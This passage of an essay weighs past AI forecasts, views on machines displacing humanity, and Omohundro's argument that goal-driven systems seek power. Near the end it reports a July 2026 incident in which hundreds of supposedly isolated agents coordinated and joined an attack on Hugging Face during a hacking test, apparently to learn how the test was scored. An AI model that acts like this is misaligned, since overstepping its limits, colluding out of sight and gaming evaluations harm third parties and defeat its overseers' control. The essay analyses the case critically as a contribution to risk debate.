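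Sutton has gone almost as far. The journalist Garrison Lovely opens *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* with statements by Sutton. In 2015 Sutton asked listeners to imagine that everything fails and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence", a phrase Moravec had published in 2000, and that "we should not resist succession". NUS News reported him calling the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" in June 2025. In February 2026 he told an audience at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles that AI was the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and should be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton).

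Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the writer David A. Price calls people who think this way "cheerful apocalyptics". He was used to two camps, optimists who thought people could easily align AI with human interests and doomers who wanted to stop developing it before it killed everyone. Then he met a third sort of person, who asked what the big deal was. People objected to this attitude before the AI risk community existed. The *Wired* article that carried Moravec's predictions also quoted Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, who complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

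For a reader who wants people to keep control of their future, Moravec's and Sutton's views are not evidence that AI is safe, because both agree with people worried about AI that machines will take over. Schmidhuber partly agrees too, since he expects machines to escape human control. Ng and LeCun were calm in those years partly because they thought human-level AI was far away. Kurzweil is the only person in the table who both expected human-level AI soon and thought that people would stay in charge, and he conceded that no technical safeguard could guarantee it. So the outsiders who show most clearly that AI risk thinkers weren't alone in expecting rapid progress give little support to the view that rapid progress will go well.

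Moravec and Sutton do disagree with Yudkowsky about how people will lose control. Moravec imagined decades of growing wealth and a gentle handover, while Yudkowsky expected a machine to become unstoppable in weeks or hours. People living through a gradual handover would have time to notice it and perhaps change course. Sutton also thinks cooperation between people and machines can make the transition peaceful. These are real disagreements about likelihood, but they concern how and how fast people would lose control.

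### Shorter dates and new fears

Hinton and Bengio were outside forecasters who became worried when they began to expect advanced AI sooner. Hinton had already doubted in 2015 that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones, so he mainly changed his mind about when the danger would arrive. Bengio had treated the subject as a matter for a later generation. Their example shows that a good deal of expert calm depended on long timelines, and it supports the AI risk thinkers who said early on that the subject deserved attention whatever the date. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Will AI kill everyone?* argues that critics can no longer dismiss the danger as a fringe idea that real experts don't take seriously.

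An earlier date is not in itself evidence that AI will be harmful. If controlling a more intelligent machine is easy, it is easy in 2030 as well as in 2070. The date matters only if safety research takes so long that an early arrival would leave it unfinished. LeCun's estimate fell from 50 or 100 years to about ten, but he is no more worried than before, because he thinks engineers can build in safeguards as they go.

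A second project by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that timing explains a good part of the disagreement among careful forecasters. In April and May 2023, it brought together sceptical and worried forecasters to debate the risks from AI. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills or permanently cripples humanity, by 2100. When asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups together, but the best one would be expected to close only about one point of the gap. If that is right, several more years of accurate forecasts about AI progress will change few minds about the danger.

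### Evidence about the danger itself

These forecasts do bear on one part of the danger, the chance of a sudden jump in capability. If capable AI needs vast amounts of compute, an AI can't improve itself merely by rewriting its own program. It has to rent, steal or build hardware, which takes time and is easier to notice. Jacob Cannell, in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, says he correctly predicted that AGI would need training compute on the scale of a brain's, and that this largely defeats Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden jump from a modest rewrite. His inference about speed is justified, but it doesn't settle whether people could control an AI that grows more capable over several years in a company's own data centres, with all the hardware it needs.

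Evidence on that question has to come from how AI systems behave. One early prediction about their behavior didn't depend on computing power. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources and improve itself, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Armstrong and colleagues included his argument in their five famous AI predictions, along with Kurzweil's, though nobody could yet test it.

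The prediction deserves credit only if it is this specific. A commenter on Matthews' essay asked what risk thinkers had added to *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984), and if imagining a hostile machine is enough, the screenwriters deserve credit too. Omohundro went further by explaining why a machine without hostility or any wish for power might still cause harm.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits part of his argument. METR, which investigated it, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the test they were taking would be scored. Systems with an ordinary goal thus did harm that nobody had requested, because it helped with that goal. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until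 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, had already claimed that language models showed the field's old worries to be real and significant in practice. The attack makes that claim harder to deny.

The incident doesn't show that such systems have lasting aims of their own, or that they would resist permanent shutdown. People discovered the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. The attack also happened during a test of hacking ability, which gave the agents reason to look for weaknesses, so it may exaggerate how often similar systems would do this in ordinary work. To support the larger warning, researchers would need to see agents hide their aims from the people who train them, keep pursuing those aims across many tasks, and escape correction. Moravec's graph provides no evidence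 about whether agents will do these things.
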